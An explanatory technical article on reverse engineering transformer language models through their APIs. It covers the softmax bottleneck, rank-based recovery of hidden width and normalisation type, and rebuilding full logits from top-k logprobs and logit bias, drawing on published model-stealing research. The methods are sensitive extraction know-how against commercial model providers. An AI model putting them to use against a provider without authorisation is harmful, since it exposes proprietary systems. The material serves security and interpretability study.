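# Reverse Engineering Transformers from Their Outputs: Configuration Recovery and Logit Projection

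## What a transformer computes and what an outsider can see

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every token (piece of text) that could come next. Reverse engineering one means inferring how it is built or how it reaches a prediction. Security researchers and auditors mostly don't have the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so they send prompts through an API (the programming interface over which a company sells access) and study what comes back. Interpretability researchers have the weights and want to know which internal parts produce which behaviour. Both groups rely heavily on the matrix that converts the model's last internal vector into a score for each possible next token.

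Outsiders have to infer how a model is built because companies rarely publish it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives neither the model's size nor its architecture. They were interested in security and how much a rival could extract. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta also considered customers, who might want to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model or is reselling someone else's.

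### From tokens to logits

A program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of size V. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's at about 100,000.

The model then converts each token into a vector of d numbers by looking it up in an embedding matrix with one row per token. The model's width, d, ranged from 4,096 to 8,192 in those LLaMA models. Older models then added a second vector to mark the token's position in the text. Most newer models build position into the attention step instead.

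From here on the model keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, and passes it through L layers, where L is the depth. Each layer contains an attention block and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, and both add their output to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe a layer with two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

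$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Information moves between positions only in the attention block. The block consists of H heads that work in parallel, each with its own four matrices. To update position i, a head computes a weight for every position j up to and including i, and then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions:

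$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j .$$

Softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which earlier positions count, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from them. The number $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the vectors inside one head, usually $d$ divided by $H$.

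The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to give $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$. Many recent models add a third, gating matrix but keep the same overall structure.

Since every block only adds, the stream after the last layer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, as interpretability work often does, but real models have it. A typical model rescales the vector before each attention block and before each MLP, and once more after the last layer. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The last rescaling produces the final hidden state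 h, and one multiplication remains:

$$z = Wh.$$

The output matrix W has V rows and d columns. Papers also call it the unembedding, the softmax matrix or the embedding projection. The V entries of z are the logits, and each is the dot product of h with one token's row of W. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, W holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, which is about 131 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the model's parameters.

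V, d, L and H belong to the model's configuration, the settings that fix the architecture before training. The configuration also covers the inner width of the MLPs, the type of normalisation, whether the embedding and output matrices share weights, and the numerical precision (how many bits each number takes up). *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's LLaMA-3 8B as its representative case. In that model, the MLPs are 3.5 times as wide as the residual stream, and four heads share each set of key and value matrices.

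Some of these settings are easier to infer from the outputs than others. The width is one dimension of W, so it constrains every output the model can produce. Depth and head count affect the logits only through h, and the equation $z = Wh$ is the same however many layers it took to compute h. An outsider therefore needs other evidence, such as response times, to infer the depth.

### A toy model

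A model small enough to work by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has four tokens, A, B, C and D, so V = 4. Its width is d = 2, and it has no normalisation. Its output matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the rows in the order A, B, C, D. Suppose that some prompt produces the state h = (2, 1). A's logit is then 1·2 + 0·1 = 2, B's is 1, C's is 2 + 1 = 3 and D's is 2 − 1 = 1, so z = (2, 1, 3, 1).

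The model turns logits into probabilities with the same softmax function that the attention heads use:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The four exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 20.086 and 2.718, and they sum to 32.911. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.2245 for A, 0.0826 for B, 0.6103 for C and 0.0826 for D. The serving software then draws a token at random with these probabilities.

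Many interfaces also let the user divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, lowering C's probability to 0.43 and raising B's and D's to 0.16 each.

### The constant that softmax removes

Adding 10 to every logit in the toy model changes the logits from (2, 1, 3, 1) to (12, 11, 13, 11). Each exponential and the total all grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, so the probabilities do not change. The same holds for any constant, so someone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell whether a constant was added to the logits.

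APIs that expose these numbers usually return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how they relate to the logits:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The subtracted term is the same for every token, so the logprobs preserve the differences between logits but not their absolute level. In the toy model the term is log 32.911 = 3.494, and the logprobs are −1.494, −2.494, −0.494 and −2.494. C is ahead of A by exactly 1 in both the logits and the logprobs.

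The subtracted term changes from prompt to prompt, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to compare many outputs. With logprobs for the whole vocabulary there is a simple remedy, which is to subtract their mean. Finlayson and colleagues use this operation under its statistical name, the centred log-ratio transform:

$$\text{clr}(p)_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log p_j.$$

The toy logprobs have a mean of −1.744, and subtracting it leaves (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75). The original logits have a mean of 1.75, and subtracting that leaves the same four numbers. So an outsider with a full list of logprobs can compute exactly what an insider would get by centring the true logits.

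Centring has the same effect as subtracting the average row of W, here (0.75, 0.25), from every row before multiplying by h, so it does not recover the mean. An outsider can therefore recover at most this centred version of W from logprobs. That is enough to predict the model's output, because the average row does not affect any probability.

Someone who sees logprobs for only a few tokens cannot compute the mean over the vocabulary. They can instead pick one visible token as a reference and measure the others relative to it, as Carlini and colleagues did when they set the top token's logit to zero.

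### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can use depends on what the interface returns. The table lists the levels of access from least to most, with the output each gives for the toy model in the state h = (2, 1).

| Access | What comes back | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The sampled token | C, on about 61% of draws |
| One logprob | The sampled token and its logprob | C: −0.494 |
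| Top-k logprobs | The k likeliest tokens with their logprobs | For k = 2, C: −0.494 and A: −1.494 |
| Top-k with logit bias | The same list, after the user adds chosen numbers to chosen logits | With +10 on B, B: −0.001 and C: −8.001 |
| All logits | Every entry of z | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| Full weights | W, h and every intermediate vector | The whole calculation |

An outsider who sees only text can still roughly estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt a thousand times and counting the answers, but this is slow and noisy, and tokens with tiny probabilities may never appear. Anthropic's interface for software written to OpenAI's format gives this text-only access. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, it ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias, and the logprobs field in the response is always empty.

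A single logprob per generated token gives that token's probability exactly, whereas counting samples only estimates it. But one logprob does not determine the difference between any two logits, so the user has to repeat the prompt until other tokens appear. Ellis and colleagues designed their attack for this level of access because, they say, most commercial providers have restricted their interfaces to it. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that the GPT-5.4 series returns the sampled token's logprob with an empty list of alternatives.

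The retreat looks less uniform than Ellis and colleagues suggest. Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference still lists options for logit bias and for returning up to 20 alternatives per position, but warns that support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. An outsider's access can therefore depend on the model as much as on the company, and a given model may not accept every documented parameter.

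Logit bias lets a developer ban a token by adding −100 to its logit, or force it by adding 100. Combined with top-k logprobs, it also reveals the logprobs of tokens that would otherwise fall outside the top k. In the toy model, B is not among the top two, but a bias of +10 puts it first, 8 above C. Subtracting the 10 correctly places B's true logit 2 below C's. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers every logit up to the shared constant.

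OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the problem. According to the undated personal page *llm api probs*, one of OpenAI's changes was to report logprobs from before the logit bias is applied, so the bias still affects which token comes out but no longer alters the reported numbers. The levels are also not a strict ranking, because logit bias leaks information even when the interface returns no logprobs. A user can adjust the biases until the emitted token changes, then infer the gap between two logits from the adjustment.

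Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned all the logits, but they started by assuming such access to work out the mathematics. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers withhold the full output because it is large, at around 100,000 numbers per generated token for a model with GPT-4's vocabulary, and because it is useful to anyone who wants to train a copy. A model's developer has its full weights, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model.

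An outsider can measure response time at every level, so it does not fit on this scale. Carlini and colleagues assumed in their analysis that an attacker learns nothing from it. Ellis and colleagues use it as one of their two main sources of evidence, arguing that a provider cannot easily hide it.

### Two uses of one matrix

An outsider has outputs and wants W. Every output is the same W multiplied by a different h, so the logits are related in the same way for every prompt. In the toy model, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and D's always equals A's minus B's. The four logits therefore contain only two free numbers. Similarly, the V logits of a real model contain only d free numbers, which is how outsiders infer the width. With enough outputs they can also infer W, but only up to a change of basis, because mixing the internal coordinates by any invertible matrix G, which replaces W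 with WG and h with $G^{-1}h$, leaves every logit the same.

A researcher with the weights already has W and can apply it to vectors other than h. Every vector that a head or an MLP adds to the residual stream has length d, so it can be multiplied by W to give a score for each token in the vocabulary, which is called logit projection. If an MLP in the toy model adds (0, 1) to the stream, the projection is (0, 1, 1, −1), so this addition raises the scores of B and C by 1 each, lowers D's by 1 and leaves A's unchanged. Projecting the whole stream at an intermediate layer is known as the logit lens.

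In the toy model these scores are exact, because the model multiplies the stream directly by W. A real model normalises the stream first, which rescales each contribution by an amount that depends on all the others. Scores for vectors from early layers are also harder to interpret, because training fits W to the final hidden state and later layers may change an early vector substantially before any of it reaches the output. Multiplying a vector by W always produces a ranked list of tokens, even if the model doesn't use the vector to promote them.

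## Finding a model's width from the rank of its logits

An outsider can find a model's width d by computing the rank of its logits. This requires the full set of logits for somewhat more than d different prompts, or several thousand prompts for a large model.

### The rank lemma

Suppose an outsider sends n prompts and places the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, with V rows and n columns. Each column is W times a final hidden state. If H is the matrix with those n hidden states as its columns, then

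$$Q = WH.$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The product of two matrices never has a higher rank than either of them. W has d columns and H has d rows, so neither has a rank above d, and therefore

$$\text{rank}(Q) \le d,$$

however many prompts the outsider sends.

This limit becomes an equality if W and H both have rank d. When W has rank d, it sends linearly independent hidden states to linearly independent logit vectors, so Q has the same rank as H, which is d. Carlini and colleagues argue that both assumptions are very likely to hold. They fail only if the hidden states or the columns of W span fewer than d dimensions.

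In the toy model, the states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4) give the logits (2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 3, 4, −2) and (3, 4, 7, −1). The third state is the sum of the first two, and so is the third logit vector. Every other state is a linear combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so the rank stays at two no matter how many more prompts are run.

Logprobs complicate this slightly because log-softmax subtracts a different constant from each prompt's logits. The constants for these three prompts are 3.494, 4.351 and 7.066. The first two sum to 7.845, so the third logprob vector differs from the sum of the other two by about 0.78 in every entry. The three logprob vectors are therefore linearly independent, and an outsider who used their rank as the width would conclude that the toy model has width 3. In general, raw logprobs can have rank d + 1.

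Centring each vector over the vocabulary fixes this. The centred vectors are (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75), (−0.5, 1.5, 2.5, −3.5) and (−0.25, 0.75, 3.75, −4.25), and the third is again the sum of the other two.

### The softmax bottleneck

This limit was known well before anyone used it to measure a model. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) asked whether it made recurrent networks, the main kind of language model before transformers, worse at predicting text. Let A be the matrix of true log probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. They proved that if d < rank(A) − 1, no choice of parameters makes the model's probabilities correct in every context. The 1 accounts for the extra dimension that logprobs can have. They also conjectured that A has a high rank for natural language, in which case the limit would make the models' predictions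 worse.

In 2024, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. concurrently used this limit to measure a model's width. Their method works whether or not the bottleneck harms the model. But a developer who thought the bottleneck was harmful would have a reason to remove it, and the method would not work on a model without it.

Recent theory suggests that the bottleneck mostly affects unlikely tokens and does little harm to the predictions that matter most. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proved that even a random W can provide accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large m. They also derived upper bounds on how many probabilities any trained W can specify.

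*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives a related result in geometric terms, with each token's row of W as a point in d-dimensional space. The tokens with the highest logits are the points furthest along the direction of the hidden state. If k points form a face of the polytope (the solid whose corners are the outermost points), some direction gives exactly those k tokens the same logit, higher than all the others. Making the hidden state longer in that direction brings the probabilities as close as desired to an even split among the k tokens. The paper shows that a suitable W can do this for every set of k tokens as long as k is at most d/2, which is 2,048 tokens at a width of 4,096.

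The toy model is too narrow for this to help much. A's row, (1, 0), is the midpoint of C's and D's rows, so A's logit is always the average of theirs. Therefore, no prompt can make A the single most likely token.

There is also some evidence against the conjecture that language has a high rank. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested it on a sample of real next-token distributions and found that logits of rank d could approximate them much more closely than even the largest trained models did. The models were therefore not making full use of their rank. It is unclear whether the result would hold for a larger sample, because a small set of distributions is easier to fit at low rank.

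In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) think the harm from the rank limit occurs during training. The training signal starts as one number for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and multiplying by W's transpose compresses these V numbers to d before they reach the rest of the network. They measured that the output layer suppresses 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's norm, and they call for new designs. If developers adopt such designs, they may remove the rank limit for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

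### Measuring the rank

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the rounding errors make the columns of a measured matrix slightly independent of one another. Its rank therefore almost never matches that of the exact matrix. The standard remedy is to compute the singular values, which measure how strongly the columns vary along perpendicular directions, ordered from strongest to weakest. If the exact matrix has rank d, the measured one has d large singular values followed by a tail of small ones that would be zero without rounding errors.

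The outsider collects more than d output vectors, centres them over the vocabulary if they are logprobs, and computes the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the matrix. Carlini and colleagues then take as the width the position i where the ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{i+1}}$$

is largest.

The toy model shows why they use a ratio rather than a difference. The exact logits of the three prompts have singular values 10.68, 2.43 and 0. Suppose an error changes D's last logit from −1 to −0.9. The singular values become 10.67, 2.44 and 0.033, so the matrix now has rank 3. The largest ratio still gives the correct width of 2, because the second value is about 73 times the third, while the first is only 4.4 times the second. The largest difference is between the first two values, which would wrongly suggest a width of 1.

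The outsider doesn't know the width d in advance, so they need a way to tell when they have collected enough outputs. With fewer than d outputs, each new one is independent of those before it, so the singular values show no break and the rank gives only a lower bound on d. On the open research model Pythia-1.4B, Carlini and colleagues could not identify the width from fewer than 2,048 outputs, and beyond that number the count of significant singular values stopped rising. Finlayson and colleagues' algorithm keeps adding prompts until the rank is 100 below the number of outputs, and they found that d + 1,000 outputs are enough.

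Any subset of the vocabulary with comfortably more than d tokens normally gives the same rank, so the outsider doesn't need every token. Centring still works on the subset, since softmax subtracts the same constant from every token's logit. Finlayson and colleagues use this to cut the requests needed for one width measurement from order Vd/k to order d²/k, where each request returns k logprobs. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this reduces the number of requests by a factor of about 24.

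The largest-ratio rule needs fairly clean data. Ellis and colleagues, who had only single logprobs, found no clear break in their singular values and had to write a different detector.

### Results on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models whose widths are public.

| Model | Precision | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32-bit | 768 | 757 |
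| GPT-2 XL | 32-bit | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16-bit | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 16-bit | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 16-bit | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The reported margin on each measurement is one or two either way. An error of one hardly matters in practice because developers choose widths that divide evenly among the attention heads and suit the hardware, so anyone who measures 2,047 can safely round it to 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues got similar results using single-token prompts on three smaller Pythia models with widths between 512 and 1,024. The singular values dropped exactly at the model's width, d, every time.

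The estimate for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, was 757, which is 11 short of its true width of 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues ran 10,000 queries and examined the final hidden states directly. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits, the states varied in 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic they varied in all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the others. At low precision, rounding errors had hidden those directions. The table of results lists GPT-2 Small as a 32-bit model, but the appendix attributes the 757 directions to bfloat16, so it isn't clear which format the original measurement used.

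The effect of rounding can be estimated. If every entry of Q has an independent error with standard deviation ε, the largest singular value of the errors alone is about

$$\varepsilon\left(\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{n}\right).$$

A real direction shows up only if its singular value is above this level. The singular values of real directions grow roughly in proportion to √n, so extra prompts make weak directions easier to see at first. Once n is well above V, the level grows at the same rate as the singular values, and only better precision helps. The method therefore counts the directions that a model uses strongly enough to detect, and for GPT-2 Small that number is slightly below the width.

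### OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues also measured the widths of five commercial models by rebuilding the logits from top-5 logprobs and logit bias. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of one or two dollars each. OpenAI told them that all three were exactly right. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because nobody had publicly confirmed these widths before and the researchers did not know them in advance.

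The other two were versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time. Measuring their widths cost $200 and $800. OpenAI also confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still concluded that the width was probably 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured range. They also reasoned that errors in the data, whether from their own code or OpenAI's, would raise the measured rank above the true width. For example, they said 504 corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600.

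Errors could explain the extra 504 in rank only if at least 504 outputs, more than 8 per cent of the sample, were corrupted, because replacing one column of a matrix can raise its rank by at most one. Some corruption is plausible, because Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API answered the same request with one of several slightly different outputs, and they had to assemble each full vector from many requests. But they had a procedure for telling the different outputs apart, and it would have had to fail quite often to corrupt that many outputs.

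The claim about powers of two is weaker. Two of the six open models in the table above have widths that are not powers of two, as do the two middle sizes of the first LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656) and OpenAI's babbage-002 (1,536).

Ellis and colleagues use a looser convention, rounding their estimates to the nearest multiple of 128. The only multiple of 128 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608, or nine times 512. This width would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs, so it is a better guess than 4,096. The data alone support only a width of about 4,650 or less, and even that assumes that rounding did not hide any weak directions, as it did in GPT-2 Small.

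Doubling the sample to 12,000 outputs could have settled the matter. If about 8 per cent of outputs were corrupted, the number of corrupted ones would have roughly doubled and the drop would have moved to around 5,100, whereas it would have stayed where it was if the true width was 4,608. The same check would help detect random corruption on any API, but not a fixed number of fake dimensions that a provider deliberately adds to the output.

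### LayerNorm or RMSNorm

The rank can also reveal which normalisation a model applies just before W. RMSNorm only rescales the vector. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, then rescales the result, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and usually adds a learned bias vector.

Subtracting the average makes the entries sum to zero, which confines the vector to d − 1 dimensions. The learned factors don't change that number. The bias then shifts this space away from the origin, so its vectors span all d dimensions again and the ordinary width measurement still gives d. Carlini and colleagues found that every model with LayerNorm in a public survey of architectures had the bias enabled.

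An outsider can cancel the bias by averaging the outputs over all the prompts and subtracting the average from each output. This differs from centring over the vocabulary, which takes a separate average within each output. Under LayerNorm, the rank then falls to d − 1. Under RMSNorm, it stays at d because the hidden states lie on the surface of an ellipsoid around the origin and don't share any flat (d − 1)-dimensional space.

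A two-dimensional example illustrates the LayerNorm case. Suppose all the toy model's states lie on the line $h_1 + h_2 = 3$, which does not pass through the origin, and three prompts give the states (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3). Their logits are (2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 2, 3, −1) and (0, 3, 3, −3), which have rank 2. Subtracting their average, (1, 2, 3, −1), from each leaves (1, −1, 0, 2), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, −2), which have rank 1.

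Carlini and colleagues first tried the test on open models. The d-th singular value fell as expected for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. The test always worked in 32-bit precision. At lower precision, they had to subtract the average over all outputs instead of a single reference output. Computing this average in the lower precision before switching to 64-bit arithmetic for the singular values also helped.

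They then applied the method to the logprobs they had already collected from ada and babbage, and both models showed the fall expected from LayerNorm. They could not test the gpt-3.5 models because they had deleted the data from those models for security reasons before they thought of the method.

The hardest case they tried was Gopher-7B, a model with a published architecture but private weights. It uses RMSNorm and has bias terms, including one added directly to the logits, so they checked whether biases alone would produce a false sign of LayerNorm. The d-th singular value stayed high, so the biases did not.

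In models like Gopher, a bias on the logits can raise the ordinary rank to d + 1, and subtracting the average brings it back to d. The rank also falls by one with LayerNorm, so an outsider who doesn't already know d has to tell the two cases apart by checking which of the two ranks is a plausible width. A fall from 1,024 to 1,023 suggests LayerNorm, while a fall from 1,025 to 1,024 suggests RMSNorm with a bias on the logits.

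### Capped logits

All of this assumes that the logits are W times h, or differ from it only by a constant. Google's Gemma 2 models break that assumption. They pass each logit z through the function

$$\psi(z) = \kappa \tanh(z/\kappa), \qquad \kappa = 30,$$

which keeps it between −30 and 30. Small logits hardly change, but a logit of 10 becomes 9.65 and a logit of 20 becomes 17.48.

The toy model's state (3, 4) gives A, B and C logits of 3, 4 and 7, which capping changes to 2.99, 3.98 and 6.88. C's logit was the sum of A's and B's before capping, but it is now 0.09 less than their sum. This difference depends on the hidden state, so the capped logits no longer follow one fixed linear rule.

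For logits well below the cap, a series expansion shows what happens to the rank:

$$\psi(z) = z - \frac{z^3}{3\kappa^2} + \dots$$

The first term is the ordinary logit and has rank at most d. The second contains the cube of $w \cdot h$, where w is the token's row of W, and expanding the cube gives every product of three entries of h. There are d(d+1)(d+2)/6 different products, or more than 11 billion for a width of 4,096. This is far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary, so in exact arithmetic the bottleneck no longer limits the rank. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) proposed using this effect to escape the bottleneck, by applying a learned increasing function to each logit.

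The width may still be detectable even when the exact rank is lost. The linear term is still the largest, so the singular values may drop after position d, though less sharply and to a tail well above rounding error. How visible the drop is would depend on how large the logits are compared with 30. None of the studies above checked this, and Carlini and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues, and Ellis and colleagues all tested their methods on other model families.

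The closest measurement on Gemma 2 itself comes from *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on internal states. It used a linear approximation to predict how far an intervention could move the logits of two answer labels. The prediction was off by a median of 28 per cent on Gemma 2, compared with 2.1 to 5.6 per cent on models without a cap. Removing the cap with the same weights eliminated most of the difference. So the cap's distortion is large enough to matter for at least some purposes, although two label logits aren't enough to determine how it affects the singular values of the whole matrix.

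An outsider with the capped logits could undo the cap, since tanh has an inverse and κ is public for Gemma 2. This is harder with logprobs because the inverse requires the absolute level of the capped logits, which softmax removes. The outsider would have to guess a separate constant for every prompt, and could search for the constants that make the resulting matrix closest to low rank.

The order of the tokens may offer an easier way around the cap. Capping never changes this order, because tanh is an increasing function, and Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order alone can reveal the width. They replaced each token's logit with its position in the ranking, subtracted the average position, and computed singular values as before. On Pythia 70M, whose width d is 512, they found a large gap in the singular values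 immediately after position d.

Their argument that this works assumes that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, that every token's logit varies by about the same amount across contexts, and that the logits of different tokens are only weakly correlated. Under those conditions, the correlations between tokens' positions in the ranking are nearly proportional to the correlations between their logits, so most of the low-rank structure survives. They found that, on real hidden states, the equal-variance assumption held well for most tokens but the Gaussian assumption was only a rough approximation. If the assumptions hold about as well for Gemma 2, the cap should make no difference to this version of the test. But the method needs rankings that go deep into the vocabulary, and an API that lists only the 20 most likely tokens does not return them directly.

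## Rebuilding full logits through a restricted interface

Measuring a model's width takes thousands of full logit vectors, which commercial APIs did not return. But until March 2024, OpenAI's API returned the five highest logprobs at each position and let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Users could combine these features to work out every logit, up to the additive constant that softmax removes.

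### Comparing with a reference token

To find the logit of token i, a user can add a bias B large enough to lift the token into the visible top five. The bias also changes the constant that softmax subtracts, because token i now contributes more to the sum of exponentials. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing i with a reference token R in the same response, where R is the token that the model ranks first without any bias.

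Let z be the original logits, y the logprobs that the API returns with the bias in place, and S the new sum of exponentials. Then

$$y_R = z_R - \log S, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels log S and leaves

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

Carlini and colleagues give this formula with −B, which is a sign error. Finlayson and colleagues derived an equivalent formula with the sign shown here.

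In the toy model the logits are (2, 1, 3, 1), and C is the reference. Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens, so D is hidden. A bias of 5 raises D's logit from 1 to 6, and the API returns log probabilities of −0.072 for D and −3.072 for C. The formula gives −3.072 + 0.072 + 5 = 2, which is the correct amount by which C's original logit exceeds D's. Using −B instead of +B would give −8, incorrectly placing D above C, the model's top token.

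Of the five visible logprobs, one goes to the reference token and four to biased tokens, so each query reveals four logits. Recovering the logits for a 100,000-token vocabulary therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. OpenAI charged by the token, and gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query. To spread that overhead over more logits, Carlini and colleagues made the model generate the same token x repeatedly by giving x a large bias and the four target tokens a smaller one. Each position in the run acts as a new prompt, one token longer than the last, and reveals four more logits. A run of 50 reduces the number of billed tokens per logit from 2.25 to 0.29.

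Measuring ada's width with this method took fewer than 2 million queries and cost $1, while measuring gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's width took fewer than 40 million and cost $200.

The method can work without the reference token. The model's original probabilities must sum to one, which is enough to fix the constant, so five visible logprobs can in principle reveal five logits. Both groups worked out this version and found it numerically unstable. A large bias pushes the combined probability of the visible tokens so close to one that rounding erases the remainder, which the calculation depends on. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this version was half as precise as the reference method and needed more queries, because they sometimes had to repeat a query with a different bias.

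### With one logprob or none

Carlini and colleagues also considered how much a provider would gain by restricting the interface further. They imagined an API that shows only the top token's logprob and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. A user can't lift a hidden token into view on such an API. But lowering a token's logit reduces its probability, and softmax raises all the others to compensate. If the top token's logprob is y before the user lowers token t by 1 and y′ afterwards, the original probability of t is

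$$p_t = \frac{1 - e^{\,y - y'}}{1 - 1/e}.$$

In the toy model, lowering D's logit by 1 raises C's logprob from −0.494 to −0.440, and the formula correctly gives D's probability as 0.083.

This takes one query per logit, but the top logprob changes very little for unlikely tokens. For a token with a probability of one in a million, it moves by about 0.0000006. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near the top logprob are only about 20 times closer together than that, so the change can be measured to little more than one significant digit.

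A user can measure the gap between a token's logit and the top logit even when the API returns no logprobs. At temperature 0, the API always emits the token with the highest logit after the biases are added, so the bias at which token i overtakes the top token equals this gap. In the toy model, D overtakes C at a bias of 2. The user can find that bias by binary search, halving the possible range with each query.

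Searching for many tokens at once is much faster. If the API emits token k when each token j has bias $b_j$, then

$$z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j$$

for every j, so one answer with 300 biased tokens provides about 300 inequalities. Carlini and colleagues combined these inequalities to keep an upper and a lower limit for each logit. They chose each new set of biases so that every token had a roughly equal chance of winning, which makes the answers more informative. By their estimate, this needs at most twice as many queries as the best possible method, assuming that the logits are spread evenly over their range.

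The table gives their test results. Bits of precision are the average number of binary digits on which the recovered and true logits agree. The last column shows the results scaled up to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| API shows | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 logprobs | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Top 5 logprobs | No reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
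| Top logprob | Bias of −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Token only | Inequalities, many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

With the logprobs hidden, the best method needed about 15 times as many queries and recovered logits with five fewer bits of precision. The single-logprob result is the least precise because the hypothetical API in that case also restricts the bias to two values.

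### Using a known image

Finlayson and colleagues found a way to recover many full outputs from the same model with fewer queries. All of a model's logits lie in one d-dimensional subspace, which they call the model's image. Given d independent full outputs, any other output is a weighted sum of them, apart from the softmax constant. The user measures about d logits of the new output, solves a linear system for the weights, and computes the remaining logits without querying them.

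In the toy model, A's logit is always midway between C's and D's, so a user who has measured A's logit at 1 below C's can infer that D's is 2 below C's without applying a logit bias to D.

For an API with 100,000 tokens, a width d of 4,096 and top-5 logprobs, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the shortcut reduces the calls needed for a new output from 20,000 to about 800. Collecting the first 4,096 outputs takes about 82 million calls, which they priced at $410, so the shortcut is worthwhile only for someone who wants many more outputs than that. But one user can collect these outputs and publish them for everyone else. The shortcut also helps when the API returns no logprobs. At 3.7 queries per logit, a new output would take about 15,000 queries instead of 370,000. An error in any measured logit spreads to all the computed ones, so a careful user would measure more than d logits and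 take the best fit.

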